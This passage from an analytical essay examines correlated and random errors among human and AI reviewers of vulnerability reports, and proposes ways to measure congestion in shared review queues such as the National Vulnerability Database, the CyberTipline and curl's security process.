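If two reviewers each miss 20% of mistakes and their misses are unrelated, both miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 12%, and with a correlation of 1 the second reviewer adds nothing, so both miss 20%. Two people trained at the same institution can share errors too, but two copies of one model are likely to share more. The problem would be worse if the sender also used that model, because the reviewer might find a mistaken report convincing for the same reason the sender did. One of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the vulnerability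 it warned about, but a curl maintainer caught the mistake.

Other errors come from random inconsistency. The inspector general had two specialists score each of 69 vulnerabilities, and the pairs agreed completely on only eight (12%). An AI model was about as inconsistent. Complete agreement was a strict test because it required matching on all eight components of a score. Two people who agreed on each component 77% of the time would agree on all eight about 12% of the time if their disagreements on different components were unrelated. Averaging several attempts reduces random inconsistency in scores from people or AI, but it does not remove an error that every attempt repeats.

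AI probably expands capacity most where people can check its work quickly. For example, they can run a program that demonstrates a flaw to see whether it works. Deciding whether a flaw deserves a low or a medium rating takes judgement, so an AI reviewer may only move the queue to the person who has to check its decisions.

### Measuring congestion in a shared queue

Researchers could test a shared queue for congestion by comparing delays and errors on serious reports when the same staff have few other reports to handle and when they have many. For each report, the researchers would need to know when it arrived, when somebody first examined it, what the staff decided, and how serious it later proved to be. Backlog sizes and submission totals don't show any of the last three.

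The National Vulnerability Database comes closest. Among the 226 exploited vulnerabilities, a researcher could compare delays in months with many other submissions to delays in months with few, using only the period after November 2024, when the new analysts were fully trained. Even with all 226, split evenly between busy and quiet months, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 18 percentage points or more in the share that were late. Measuring the delay in hours instead of counting late cases would help detect smaller differences.

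Amazon's 1.1 million reports to the CyberTipline offer an unusual chance to test whether reports from one source delay those from others. They contained nothing to act on and were unrelated to the urgent cases from other companies. If urgent reports took longer to reach the police in weeks when Amazon sent many reports, while the staff and the other reports stayed much the same, Amazon's reports were probably taking up reviewers' time. If the delay did not change, NCMEC's software had probably set Amazon's reports aside with little work for reviewers. This would be the comparison between sources described at the start, on a national scale.

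Serious flaws in curl are too rare for such a test, since the project published only two of high severity between 2021 and September 2026. It could instead ask trusted researchers to submit realistic test reports in busy and quiet weeks and see how quickly the team recognised the serious ones, though these reports would add to the load being measured. STOC could give the same sample of papers with known errors to some reviewers with few other papers to read and some with many, and compare how many errors each group found.

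If there were a shortage of experts across institutions, vacancies would stay open longer everywhere at once, pay would rise, and delays at one institution would grow after a different one hired. The contractor that served both NIST and CISA must have records of the hours its analysts worked for each. If more hours for one agency regularly meant fewer for the other, the two were competing for the same analysts' attention, even though each had its own queue.
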